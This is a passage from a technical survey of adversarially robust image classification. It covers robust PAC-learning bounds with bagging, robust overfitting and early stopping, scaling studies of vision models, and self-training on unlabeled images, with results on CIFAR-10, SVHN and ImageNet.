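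A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved the same realizable bound by a different method and removed the logarithms from the agnostic bound, leaving v/η². They credit Montasser with the earlier realizable result and describe their own work as independent. Their algorithm, binomial bagging, includes each training example in a subsample with probability one half. The exact version trains a robust minimizer on each of the 2^n possible subsets.

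In the agnostic case, the learner computes the share of classifiers that output +1 instead of taking a simple majority. It averages this share over several training-set sizes, then uses a held-out third of the data to choose the cut-off above which the final classifier outputs +1. The agnostic result is more relevant to photographs, where no known classifier has zero robust error.

No rule can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor, because the framework includes the case where the attacker can't change anything, and the known lower bounds for ordinary learning apply there.

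### The counting argument

Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof for the realizable case starts with n training examples on which some member of the class is robustly correct. For each example, they train the vote on the other n − 1 and attack the one left out. They claim that q, the number of successful attacks, is at most 60v, however large n is.

For each of the q failures, we choose one altered input that fools the vote and call it the witness. We then consider the robust minimizer trained on each of the 2^n subsets of the training set.

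1. Half of all subsets omit a given failed example. The vote over that half was wrong at the witness, so at least half of those minimizers were wrong there. Each witness therefore fools at least a quarter of all minimizers.
2. It follows that an average minimizer errs on at least q/4 of the q witnesses. None can err on more than q, so at least one in sixteen minimizers must err on q/5 witnesses or more.
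3. The witnesses are q fixed points, and a class of VC dimension v can produce only a limited number of different error patterns on q points, at most (eq/v)^v when q exceeds v (here e is 2.718…). Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^n/(16(eq/v)^v) subsets.
4. A minimizer trained on an example is correct on every permitted version of it, including the witness. So every subset that produces this pattern omits the same q/5 or more examples. At most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do that.

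Comparing the last two counts gives

$$2^{q/5} \le 16\left(\frac{eq}{v}\right)^{v}.$$

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only as a power of q, so the inequality fails once q is large compared with v, and q = 60v is large enough. By symmetry, the vote trained on n − 1 examples has an expected robust error of at most 60v/n. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri train votes on the first t examples for many values of t and take a majority of those votes.

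The proof works because the witnesses don't depend on which subset a minimizer saw. An attacker facing a single classifier can look for that classifier's own flaws, and in the 300-image example every classifier has different ones. The number of error patterns then does not depend on the VC dimension. An attacker facing a vote has to find one altered input that fools half of the voters. Montasser made the same comparison in terms of averages. The expected share of minimizers that a single best altered input can fool falls roughly as v/n, but that share need not fall at all if the attacker may choose a different altered input for each minimizer.

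### How many training runs the vote needs

Training all 2^n classifiers is infeasible, but both papers show that a vote over a random sample of them has the same guarantee. A number of training runs proportional to v*, plus a term for the desired confidence, is enough. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel, unlike the runs in boosting.

Montasser also proved that the dependence on v* is unavoidable in general. For every VC dimension v and every sample size, he constructed classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 on which any rule that calls the robust minimizer fewer than v* times can have robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however it combines the classifiers it receives. Ordinary learning has no such requirement, since a majority vote of three classifiers achieves the best possible rate.

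The case v = 1, where v* = 3, shows the obstacle. Suppose the learner has called the minimizer twice and received classifiers f and g. There is an input with true label +1 that only f labels −1, and another with true label −1 that only g labels +1. On both inputs f outputs −1 and g outputs +1, so no combination of the two can tell the inputs apart. A third classifier from the class would label both correctly and break the tie. Montasser shuffles the inputs at random so that the learner can't recognize them in another way, and makes the class so large that the minimizer is very unlikely to return the perfectly robust classifier. For larger v, up to 2^v − 1 classifiers can be wrong on the same input, so ties are possible until the learner has v* classifiers. At v = 10, 2,046 calls may not be enough.

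Classes with such a large v* are artificial. For linear classifiers on images the size of CIFAR-10's, v* is about 3,000, and for networks with threshold activations it is at most a polynomial in v.

### Why the 2018 lower bound still holds

Hanneke and Shaeiri write that robustness "incurs no additional distribution-free statistical cost". Because their theorem is distribution-free, it compares the hardest distribution for robust learning with the hardest for ordinary learning, which may be a different distribution. Schmidt and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning on the same distribution.

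Linear classifiers, which include the best robust classifier in the Gaussian model, make the difference concrete:

| Data | Ordinary learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model with noise proportional to d^(1/4) | 1 example | up to about ε²√d examples |
| Hardest distribution for linear classifiers, realizable case | about d/η | about d/η |

At d = 3,072 and a target error of 1%, the second row is roughly 300,000 examples before any constant factor, whereas √d is 55. The Gaussian model's robust requirement is therefore far below the worst-case requirement for ordinary learning. It is large only relative to the ordinary task in that model, which one example solves. On the hardest distributions, the learner already needs to see most of the relevant points to know their labels, and defending them against an attacker adds at most a constant factor.

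Bagging doesn't evade the 2018 bound either, because that bound covers every learning algorithm, majority votes included.

For linear classifiers the vote turns out to be unnecessary in the first place. Under an ℓ∞ attack, a linear classifier with weights w and intercept b fails on an example (x, y) when

$$y\langle w, x\rangle + y\,b - \varepsilon\|w\|_1 \le 0 .$$

This is itself a linear rule in the d + 2 quantities yx, y and 1, so the set of robust errors has a VC dimension of at most d + 2, barely above that of the class itself. Montasser and colleagues note that choosing a single classifier that minimizes robust error on the training data is then enough to learn, with a number of examples linear in that dimension. Proper rules run into trouble only for classes whose robust errors form much richer patterns than their ordinary errors.

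Photographs probably fit neither row of the table, because ordinary learning on them takes far more than one example but far fewer than the worst case for a model class as rich as modern neural networks. A theorem about all distributions can't narrow down how many extra examples robustness requires for data between these extremes.

### What follows for adversarial training

Adversarially training a single network corresponds to calling the robust minimizer once. The 2019 result and Montasser's lower bound show that one call can fail even with abundant data, so a large robust generalization gap doesn't by itself prove that the training set is too small. This weakens the inference that Schmidt and colleagues drew from their CIFAR-10 curves. It doesn't establish another explanation, because nobody has shown that any practical network class has the structure that makes proper rules fail, a question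 Montasser and colleagues listed as open in 2019.

Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether voting over adversarially trained networks improves robust generalization or reduces robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in adversarial training while robust training accuracy still rises. Neither 2026 paper contains an experiment. There is good reason to doubt that the guarantee carries over directly. Step 4 of the proof requires a classifier that is correct on every permitted version of its training images, and adversarial training only approximates this, since PGD may miss the worst change. Each voter in binomial bagging also trains on only half the images. If robust accuracy falls as steeply with fewer images as it did in the 2018 subset experiments, the vote has to compensate for considerably weaker networks. Adversarial images also often transfer between networks,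 and voting helps little when the networks make the same mistakes.

The constants are a further obstacle. For linear classifiers on CIFAR-10-sized images, 60v is about 184,000, so with 50,000 training images the bound 60v/n exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing 10% robust error would take about 1.8 million images. The 60 comes from a proof written for brevity and is probably far from the best possible constant, but "no additional cost" could still mean needing ten times as many images, which matters a great deal to anyone collecting them. The bound is even less useful for neural networks. Any network flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels on its training set has a VC dimension at least as large as that set, so the bound guarantees nothing for either ordinary or robust learning.

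Digital images also weaken the 2019 impossibility result somewhat. If colour values move in whole steps, an attacker with a radius of 8/255 has at most 17 options for each of the 3,072 values, so the number k of altered versions is finite. Montasser notes, citing earlier work, that for finite k one robust minimizer needs roughly v·log(k)/η examples. The natural logarithm of k is about 8,700 here. A single adversarially trained model can then always succeed in principle, but in the worst case it may need thousands of times as many examples as ordinary learning, a factor that the vote removes.

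### Weaker requirements

Some theorists have relaxed the problem so that a single call to the robust minimizer is enough. In learning with tolerance, the attacker has radius r, but the learner is compared with the best robust error that any classifier in the class achieves at a slightly larger radius, (1 + γ)r. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gave a simple rule for the realizable version. It runs the robust minimizer once at the larger radius, then labels each input by the majority output of the resulting classifier over a small ball around the input. On CIFAR-10 with γ = 0.25, this would mean training at radius 10/255, smoothing over a radius of 2/255, and claiming robustness at 8/255.

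The number of examples is linear in the VC dimension, but it also grows with the input dimension and with log(1/γ). At the size of a CIFAR-10 image and γ = 0.25, those extra terms multiply the VC dimension by about 5,000. Montasser's bound removes them but requires more runs. The final smoothing step is necessary because, as Ashtiani and colleagues also proved, there are classes of VC dimension 1 that no proper rule can learn robustly, even with tolerance.

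Another relaxation, probabilistic robustness, requires a classifier to withstand most of the permitted changes to an input rather than all of them. This rules out attacks that depend on a few isolated flaws, like those in the 300-image example. Proper learning rules still fail on a modified construction in which each flaw occupies a larger share of the permitted changes.

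## Experiments that vary the number of real images

The proofs don't establish how many more real images robust training requires. Schmidt and colleagues tested this directly in 2018 by training on increasingly large parts of a dataset and measuring clean and robust accuracy. Most later work on real images kept the training set fixed and changed the length of training or the size of the network, and its results affect how to interpret the 2018 curves.

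### Training on subsets

Schmidt and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They chose SVHN because it has more than 600,000 training images, which let them see what happens when data is plentiful. From each dataset they drew class-balanced random subsets of increasing size, each containing the previous one.

On each subset, they trained an ordinary network and several adversarially trained ones, each with a different attack radius. On SVHN, they also tried a second network with up to four times as many filters per layer. They then attacked every network with 20 steps of PGD at several test radii. For each subset size and test radius, they plotted only the best accuracy any network reached, because they wanted to know what the dataset allows rather than how a particular model behaves.

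As a result, the clean and robust curves mostly come from different networks. Ordinary training usually gave the best clean accuracy, while training with the largest radius gave the best robust accuracy at almost every test radius, including those smaller than the training radius.

On all three datasets, the robust curve lagged well behind the clean one, but Schmidt and colleagues didn't estimate a ratio.

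Part of that gap would appear even if robust learning were as fast as standard learning. The attacker may leave an image unaltered, so a classifier's robust accuracy can never exceed its clean accuracy. If the best possible robust accuracy on some dataset were 70%, no number of images would bring it to 80%, but the plot would make it look as if reaching 80% only required far more images. The Gaussian model has such a ceiling. On CIFAR-10, where no known method in 2018 had passed 50% robust accuracy, the curves don't show whether robust learning is slow or its ceiling is low.

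The SVHN result avoids most of this problem because it compares each curve with its own maximum. Accuracy on unaltered house numbers levelled off well before robust accuracy peaked, so over that range more images improved only robustness. This is the best evidence in the 2018 paper that robustness needs more real data, though it comes from one dataset of digits.

The CIFAR-10 experiment has two further weaknesses. The network was narrow, with 16 to 64 filters per layer, and Mądry and colleagues had already found that wider networks are more robust. Schmidt and colleagues also don't mention early stopping, which later work found to raise robust accuracy by several percentage points.

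### The thresholding layer

The Bernoulli theorem suggests that images with nearly black-and-white pixels should need little extra data if the network rounds its inputs first. To test this, Schmidt and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with a fixed first layer in place of the learned one. For each pixel value x it computes two outputs:

$$\max(x-\varepsilon,\,0) \quad\text{and}\quad \max\big(x-(1-\varepsilon),\,0\big).$$

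An attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most ε, and both outputs then stay at 0, so the layer blocks any attack on black pixels, which make up most of an MNIST image. White pixels get less protection. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can lower a white pixel from 1 to 0.9, which lowers both outputs by 0.1. The layer therefore does only part of what the rounding step in the theorem does.

Networks with this layer needed significantly fewer images to reach good robust accuracy. At ε = 0.1, adding the layer gave nearly state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST with no other change to the network or training. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, which fits the theory, since the colour values of photographs spread over the whole range.

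The original network could have learned the layer's filters, and adversarially trained MNIST networks do learn filters of this type. Schmidt and colleagues fixed the filters in advance, so the network did not have to learn them from examples. Even in their experiments, then, the number of images that robustness requires depends on more than the dataset.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing. Clean test accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so it did not reveal the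 drop in robust accuracy.

The final 48.6% is close to the 47% that Schmidt and colleagues reported for a similar network, so they probably measured a network trained well past its most robust point.

The remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network from the point in training where it performed best. Choosing that point on the test set would bias the result, so Rice and colleagues also chose it using 1,000 images held out from the training set. For a smaller network, ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% when they used the test set.

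Early stopping also explained much of the apparent progress since 2017. TRADES, a training method that balances clean against robust error, reportedly reached 56.6% robust accuracy, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance over the method of Mądry and colleagues. Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from the older method, with the same architecture and attack, by stopping early. When they trained TRADES for a full-length schedule, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

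Early stopping raises robust test accuracy by 8 points, which recovers only part of the 50-point robust generalization gap. The gap narrows by more than 8 points because the network has not yet fitted the attacked training images so closely. The difference between clean and robust test accuracy shrinks from 38 points to 29. The robust accuracies were measured with PGD, and AutoAttack would probably lower them.

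Rice and colleagues then tried other standard cures for overfitting on ResNet-18:

| Remedy | Robust accuracy at end of training | Best robust accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with held-out images | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout (blanks out a patch of each image) | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 50.9% | 53.7% |
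| 500,000 extra images with pseudo-labels | 52.9% | 59.8% |

In the first row, the left-hand figure is for the network chosen using the held-out images. In the right-hand column, every method that uses only the original 50,000 images scores between 51% and 54%. Only adding new images improved the best result, by about 6 points. That gain is somewhat overstated, because robust accuracy with the extra images varied by several points from epoch to epoch and Rice and colleagues used the test set to pick the best epoch. Still, cutout and mixup also give the network more varied inputs, and they did not produce a similar gain.

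### Does overfitting support the data explanation?

Robust overfitting weakens the evidence that prompted the 2018 claim, a robust accuracy of 47% from 50,000 training images. With the same images and the 2017 method, a better rule for when to stop training gave nearly 57% accuracy against PGD.

But a shortage of data can still explain the rest of the gap, which is most of it. Models tend to overfit when the sample is small for the task, and the remedy that raised the peak was more images. With the extra images, Rice and colleagues also no longer saw severe robust overfitting. The average final result fell mainly because results swung between epochs.

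Other datasets complicate this. At the usual radius, robust accuracy fell by 6.6 points from its peak on SVHN and by 6.7 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images, it fell by 22.8 points at a radius of 4/255, from 37.3% to 14.5%. If the drop depended only on the total number of images, it should be smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The number of images per class could explain why the drop is larger on ImageNet, which has about 1,200, than on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000, but not why it is larger than on CIFAR-100, which has only 500.

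The ImageNet run was also unusual because Rice and colleagues started from a published model and continued training it at a low learning rate. The results were very noisy, and clean accuracy fell by 13.5 points too, unlike on CIFAR-10. Some of the lost accuracy may have a different cause.

Rice and colleagues also varied the network's width while keeping the data fixed. Robust overfitting appeared at every width, but the best robust accuracy during training kept improving as the networks grew wider. So the narrower networks had not reached the highest robust accuracy possible with CIFAR-10's training data, and the earlier hope that larger networks would help was at least partly right.

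Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that, for sufficiently large networks, infinitely many solutions have almost no adversarial training error and still have good robust accuracy on new inputs. The proof requires well-separated classes, good-quality data and a suitable perturbation radius. It constructs these solutions but doesn't show that ordinary training would find them. In their analysis, some robust generalization gap is inevitable, and the network size needed to avoid overfitting depends on how smooth the true decision function is.

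### Deeper networks on ImageNet

ImageNet has more than twenty times as many images as CIFAR-10, so it is a natural place to look for the benefits of scale. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, kept its training set fixed and changed the depth of the network:

| Layers | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
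| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

They allowed changes of up to 16/255 and ran the attack for 2,000 steps. The targeted attack tried to push each image towards one wrong class, chosen at random from 999. This is much harder than causing any error at all, which is why these networks appear to beat the 37.3% in the previous experiment even though the allowed changes were four times as large. The numbers can be used to compare the networks in the table with one another, but not with CIFAR-10 results.

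With the same images, robust accuracy rose by 4.5 points as the depth roughly quadrupled. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy under adversarial training, but only 0.5 points of clean accuracy under ordinary training.

Xie and Yuille concluded that 152 layers are too few and that such networks may underfit attacked images. The rise in test accuracy doesn't establish underfitting, because a larger network can generalize better even when a smaller one already fits the training set. Rice and colleagues saw larger networks improve while overfitting at every size. Measuring robust accuracy on the training images would help to distinguish underfitting from poorer generalization.

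The training recipe mattered more than depth. When Xie and Yuille trained the 152-layer network on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images, its robust accuracy was 20.9%. Removing the clean images raised this to 39.2%. They traced the problem to batch normalization, a standard component that rescales a network's internal values using averages over the current batch of images. Clean and attacked images have different averages, so a single set of statistics doesn't fit either kind well. With separate statistics for the two kinds, the network trained on the mixture reached 38.3%. Making the normalization behave the same way in training and testing raised the network trained only on attacked images to 42.2%.

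Together these changes raised robust accuracy by about 21 points without any new photographs. The weakness of the original recipe was also easy to miss, because the network trained on the mixture scored 56.2% against 10 steps of PGD, higher than the improved network. Its weakness showed only against much longer attacks.

Xie and Yuille varied model size but not the number of ImageNet images. Their experiment therefore shows that model size matters, but not how much ImageNet-scale networks would gain from more data, or whether larger networks would gain more than small ones.

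### Pretrained models with up to 22 billion images

Models trained without adversarial training have used much larger training sets. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 such vision models, with 1.2 million to 22 billion training images and 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. It measured the attack success rate, which is the share of images that a model classifies correctly at first and gets wrong after the attack, so a lower rate is better.

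Their attacks differ from the ones in the rest of this literature. They place no limit on the size of the change, as long as a person can still recognize the object, and they don't use the model's gradients. The six categories are:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- semi-transparent circles laid over the image
- semi-transparent patterns of polygons
- objects cut out and placed on black or noisy backgrounds
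- common corruptions such as noise, blur and weather effects
- artistic versions of the objects, such as paintings and embroidery

None of these involves searching for a change that fools the model being tested. The study therefore measures tolerance of odd-looking images, so a model can do well on it and still fail against PGD within 8/255.

Averaged over the six categories, the attack success rate fell by 3.16 points for every tenfold increase in training images, and by 13.39 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. These two slopes overlap, because larger models usually have larger training sets. The correlation between the two (on logarithmic scales) was 0.59. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore also fitted both at once:

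$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

Here, using the study's largest training set instead of its smallest would lower the attack success rate by only about 2 points if the number of parameters stayed the same.

The formula probably underestimates the effect of data, since the study's two comparisons between models of the same size both show a larger effect than it predicts. MetaCLIP is a family of models trained to match web images with their captions. The version trained on 2.5 billion images had an attack success rate of 24.3%, against 27.1% for the version trained on 400 million. That is a difference of 2.8 points, where the formula predicts 0.4. For BEiTv2, a smaller model, fine-tuning on about 14 million labeled images before the usual 1.2 million lowered the rate from 25.4% to 20.1%, where the formula predicts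 a drop of half a point. These are drops of roughly 3.5 and 5 points per tenfold increase in images. Two pairs aren't many, and the BEiTv2 model with more images also went through an extra stage of training.

One reason for the discrepancy is that the formula treats all images as equal. DINOv2, which learned without labels from a curated set of 142 million images, had the lowest rate of all in its largest version, 10.3%. The formula predicts about 20% for a model of that size. The best models trained on 22 billion web images, about 155 times as many, only nearly matched it. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated web-crawled from other datasets, each group had a slope of about 4.4 points per tenfold increase, but at equal size the models with web-crawled data did about 7 points worse. Pooling the groups makes data look less useful than it is within either one. (These group slopes don't adjust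 for model size.)

The choice of training images can also matter more than their number. Two models with the same architecture as the MetaCLIP pair, each trained on 2 billion images, had rates of 24.0% and 18.5%. The worse of the two did well on colour changes but badly under heavy circular masks. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the quality filter applied to its training data had removed photographs of partly hidden objects.

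The study compares existing models, so it can show that larger ones tend to cope better with these distortions, but not what would happen to any one model trained on ten times the images. The models differ in size, architecture, training objective and input resolution, and any of the last three could account for part of either slope. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test gradient-based attacks and that poor documentation of the training sets limits the analysis. They also defend the simple slope of 3.16 as the relevant one in practice, arguing that nobody trains a huge model on a tiny dataset. That is reasonable for someone choosing an existing model, but a developer deciding whether to spend money on images or parameters needs to know the effect of each.

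The study's one controlled experiment kept the photographs the same. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 for three epochs on the same 1.2 million images, half of them with a faint polygon pattern on top. They then tested it on ten easy classes under a denser and much more opaque pattern. The original network got 26% right and the fine-tuned one 87%, while six human volunteers averaged above 93%. The gain carried over to polygons of other shapes and sizes, but not to colours absent from the training patterns.

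## Experiments and theory on unlabeled images

In the 2018 subset experiments, every extra image came with a label. Labels take the most work to produce in a dataset, because a person has to look at each image, whereas a program can collect millions of images from the web. In 2019 two teams, Carmon et al. and Uesato et al., independently proposed training for robustness on unlabeled images. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 classifies about 96% of unaltered test images correctly, so it can label new images itself. These labels are called pseudo-labels.

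### Robust self-training

The method of Carmon and colleagues, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labeled images, without any attack.
2. Use it to give every unlabeled image a pseudo-label.
3. Train a new network on both sets of images with a loss that rewards robustness.

The loss in step 3 is the one from TRADES:

$$L(\theta,x,y) = -\log p_\theta(y\mid x) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big).$$

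Here p_θ(·|x) denotes the network's class probabilities for input x, and D_KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term penalizes wrong answers on the unaltered image. The second, with weight β = 6, penalizes any change in the output that the attacker can cause, and does not use the label.

On CIFAR-10, half of each training batch came from the 50,000 original images and half from 500,000 extra ones. To limit computation, Carmon and colleagues used the usual number of training steps for CIFAR-10 alone, so the network trained on each original image about 100 times and on each extra image about ten times. The run still took 28 hours on four graphics processors.

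### Unsupervised adversarial training

Uesato and colleagues reasoned that a classifier can fail under attack either because it gets the unaltered image wrong or because the attack changes its answer. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, with about 87% clean and 46% robust accuracy, the first kind of failure accounts for 13 percentage points and the second for 41. Checking whether an attack changes the answer requires no label, so unlabeled images can help reduce the second, larger kind of failure.

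They tried three versions of their method, unsupervised adversarial training. With fixed targets, an ordinary classifier assigns pseudo-labels once, as in robust self-training, and adversarial training treats them as true. With online targets, the network's current output on the unaltered image replaces the pseudo-label as the target for the attacked image. UAT++, which combines both, did best.

Carmon and colleagues also tested a method without pseudo-labels. It reached 56.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.5% for robust self-training with the same network and images. They suspect that fixing pseudo-labels in advance helps because those labels are mostly right, while a robust network's predictions during training are less accurate.

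### Unlabeled examples in the Gaussian model

Both teams proved that their methods work in the Gaussian model, where the averaged classifier estimates the class average θ from labeled examples. Self-training computes the same average with pseudo-labels. Each wrong pseudo-label subtracts θ from the sum instead of adding it, so if a share p of them is wrong, the average is (1 − 2p)θ plus noise. As with true labels, the noise shrinks as the number of examples grows. The estimate is shorter than θ but points in the same direction, and only the direction affects the classifier's decisions. But the learner needs roughly 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many examples, which is nine times as many if a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong.

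Uesato and colleagues proved that one labeled example plus a constant times ε²√d unlabeled ones gives a robust error of at most 1%. In the worked example, with inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, one labeled example gives nearly perfect pseudo-labels, so four unlabeled examples would be almost as useful as four labeled ones.

Carmon and colleagues covered a harder version, in which n₀ labeled examples are only enough to guarantee a clean error below one third. With those n₀ labels, their method reaches a robust error of at most 0.1% from

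$$288\,\varepsilon^2\, n_0\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

unlabeled examples. The guarantee for labeled examples has a 4 in place of the 288. Much of that gap comes from caution in the proof, which allows for the signal shrinking to a sixth of its true size.

Neither theorem lowers the total number of examples required. A learner with labeled data can ignore the labels, so a method that succeeded with fewer unlabeled examples than the 2018 lower bound would contradict that bound. The extra examples are still necessary in this model, but they don't need labels. The 2018 paper counted only labeled examples.

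The guarantee weakens if some of the unlabeled data is irrelevant. Carmon and colleagues modelled irrelevant examples as pure noise and proved that, if only a share α is relevant, self-training needs about 1/α² times as many unlabeled examples as it would if all were relevant. If half are irrelevant, it needs four times as many in total, including twice as many relevant ones.

### How many labels robust learning needs in general

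*A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially-Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) answered the same question without assuming a particular distribution. If the learner has as many unlabeled examples as a supervised robust learner would need labeled ones, the number of labels it needs depends on the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way while giving all permitted versions of each point the same label. This size is never larger than the VC dimension and can be far smaller. For some classes the saving in labels is arbitrarily large. Ordinary learning has no comparable saving in the worst case.

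Their algorithm closely resembles robust self-training. It learns a classifier for unaltered inputs from the few labeled examples, uses it to label the rest, and then runs a supervised robust learner on the result.

The 300-image example illustrates the saving. The learner there failed only because it didn't know which images occurred in the data, and unlabeled images show this as well as labeled ones do. Labels add nothing, and the new quantity is zero for that class of classifiers because none of them outputs −1 on every permitted version of any point.

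The full saving in labels applies only when some classifier in the class has zero robust error. Otherwise, the saving holds if the learner accepts a constant multiple of the best possible robust error. Matching the best error can take as many labels as supervised learning, so the theorem guarantees less for photographs, where no known classifier has near-zero robust error.

### Removing the labels from labeled datasets

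The cleanest experiments take a fully labeled dataset, hide most of the labels, and compare training without them to training with all of them. SVHN suits this because it has a core set of about 73,000 images and an extra set of about 531,000. Carmon and colleagues trained on the core set alone, on both sets with pseudo-labels for the extra images, and on both sets with all the true labels. The attack radius was 4/255.

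| Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labeled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| 73,000 labeled + 531,000 unlabeled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| 604,000 labeled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

The extra images raised robust accuracy by more than 10 points, and using their true labels added only 0.4 more. Carmon and colleagues also measured certified accuracy, the share of images for which a proof guarantees that no permitted attack succeeds. A stronger attack can't later reduce this figure. They used a method that adds random noise to the input many times and takes the majority answer. The extra images raised certified accuracy by 4 to 5 points, and the true labels again added less than 1.

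SVHN is a favourable case, however, because the extra images are easier than the test images and the classifier mislabeled only 1.6% of them.

Uesato and colleagues ran a harder test on CIFAR-10, keeping 4,000 labels and treating 32,000 other training images as unlabeled. Training on the 4,000 labeled images alone gave 32.5% robust accuracy. Adding the unlabeled images raised it to 54.1%, a gain they reported as 21.7 points, and using the true labels for all the images gave 55.5%. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, 60,000 unlabeled images and a radius of 0.01, the corresponding figures were 66.0%, 84.4% and 86.2%.

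They said the unlabeled images captured "over 95%" of the improvement that labeled images would have brought. The shares calculated from their accuracies are slightly lower, about 94% on CIFAR-10 (21.6 of 23.0 points) and 91% on SVHN (18.4 of 20.2). They also reported shares of 97.6% and 97.9%, roughly the result of dividing one final accuracy by the other without subtracting the starting accuracy. Even the lower shares support their main conclusion that most of the benefit comes from the images themselves.

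### Half a million extra images for CIFAR-10

Both teams took their new images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 × 32 colour pictures that researchers had gathered by entering tens of thousands of search terms into image search engines. CIFAR-10 is a small, hand-labeled subset of that collection.

With 500,000 unlabeled images, Carmon and colleagues reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy at the usual radius of 8/255, against an attack they had tuned to their own network. A later evaluation with AutoAttack measured 59.5% robust accuracy. The published TRADES network, trained on CIFAR-10 alone, had 84.9% clean accuracy and 55.4% robust accuracy. The gain of "over 5 points" in the Carmon abstract is over a different network, which was pretrained on labeled ImageNet images and had 57.4% robust accuracy.

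Comparing models with the same architecture best isolates the effect of the extra images. Trained with early stopping on only the 50,000 original images, the model reached 54.1% robust accuracy, so the extra images added about 8 points. They also eliminated robust overfitting. Stronger data augmentation on the original images alone had no similar effect.

Carmon and colleagues also used the same 500,000 images for ordinary self-training, without any attack. Clean accuracy rose only from 96.0% to 96.4%, compared with an 8-point gain in robust accuracy. That difference seems to fit the 2018 claim well, but the ordinary network had only 4 points left to gain. The extra images removed about a tenth of its errors and just under a fifth of the robust network's, which is a much smaller contrast.

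Certified accuracy also rose on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 2/255 it went from 58.6% to 63.8%.

The results of Uesato and colleagues depend more on the attack. They used a 20-step gradient attack and a stronger one called MultiTargeted, which aims at each wrong class in turn:

| Extra images | Network depth | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step attack | Robust accuracy, MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
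| None (TRADES) | 34 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| 100,000 | 34 | 86.0% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 34 | 85.9% | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 34 | 78.3% | 58.0% | 49.0% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 86.8% | 62.9% | 55.0% |
| 200,000 | 106 | 86.5% | 63.7% | 56.3% |

At equal depth, 200,000 extra images added 5 points against the weaker attack but less than 1 point against MultiTargeted. Most of the 3.7-point improvement over TRADES came with the deeper networks. Uesato and colleagues noticed that with so many images the 34-layer network had low robust accuracy even on its training data, a sign that it was too small. They didn't train the deepest network without extra images, so the table doesn't show how much depth alone would have helped.

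### How the teams selected the images

Most of the 79 million pictures show nothing that belongs to the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to select relevant ones. It had eleven classes, the ten from CIFAR-10 plus "none of these", and was trained on all 50,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and a million random pictures from the collection. They then removed every picture that nearly matched a CIFAR-10 test image and kept the 50,000 pictures per class with the highest classifier confidence. They estimated that 90% to 95% of the selected images were relevant, although many of those labeled as frogs or deer showed neither animal.

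The selection of these images relied on every label in CIFAR-10, so they are unlabeled only in a limited sense. This matters most for another experiment by Carmon and colleagues, in which they kept only some of the CIFAR-10 labels before producing pseudo-labels. With 8,000 labels, robust self-training matched the best network that had used all 50,000, and with 2,000 it was only 2 points behind. But the 500,000 extra images in those runs had still been selected using all 50,000 labels. Carmon and colleagues acknowledged this and argued that a somewhat worse selection would have changed little.

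They supported that argument by replacing some of the selected images with random ones. With a smaller network, a set that was about 80% relevant did almost as well as the full selection, and one that was half relevant still helped noticeably. A fully random set gave almost no gain but did not harm adversarial training.

Uesato and colleagues' results suggest that selection matters more than this. They filtered images by search term and then by the confidence of an ordinary ten-class classifier. Training on 500,000 of these images gave a worse network than training on 200,000, which they attributed to the larger number of off-topic pictures. The same number of images from the same source thus helped one team and hurt the other, although the teams also used different losses and training settings, which could have contributed.

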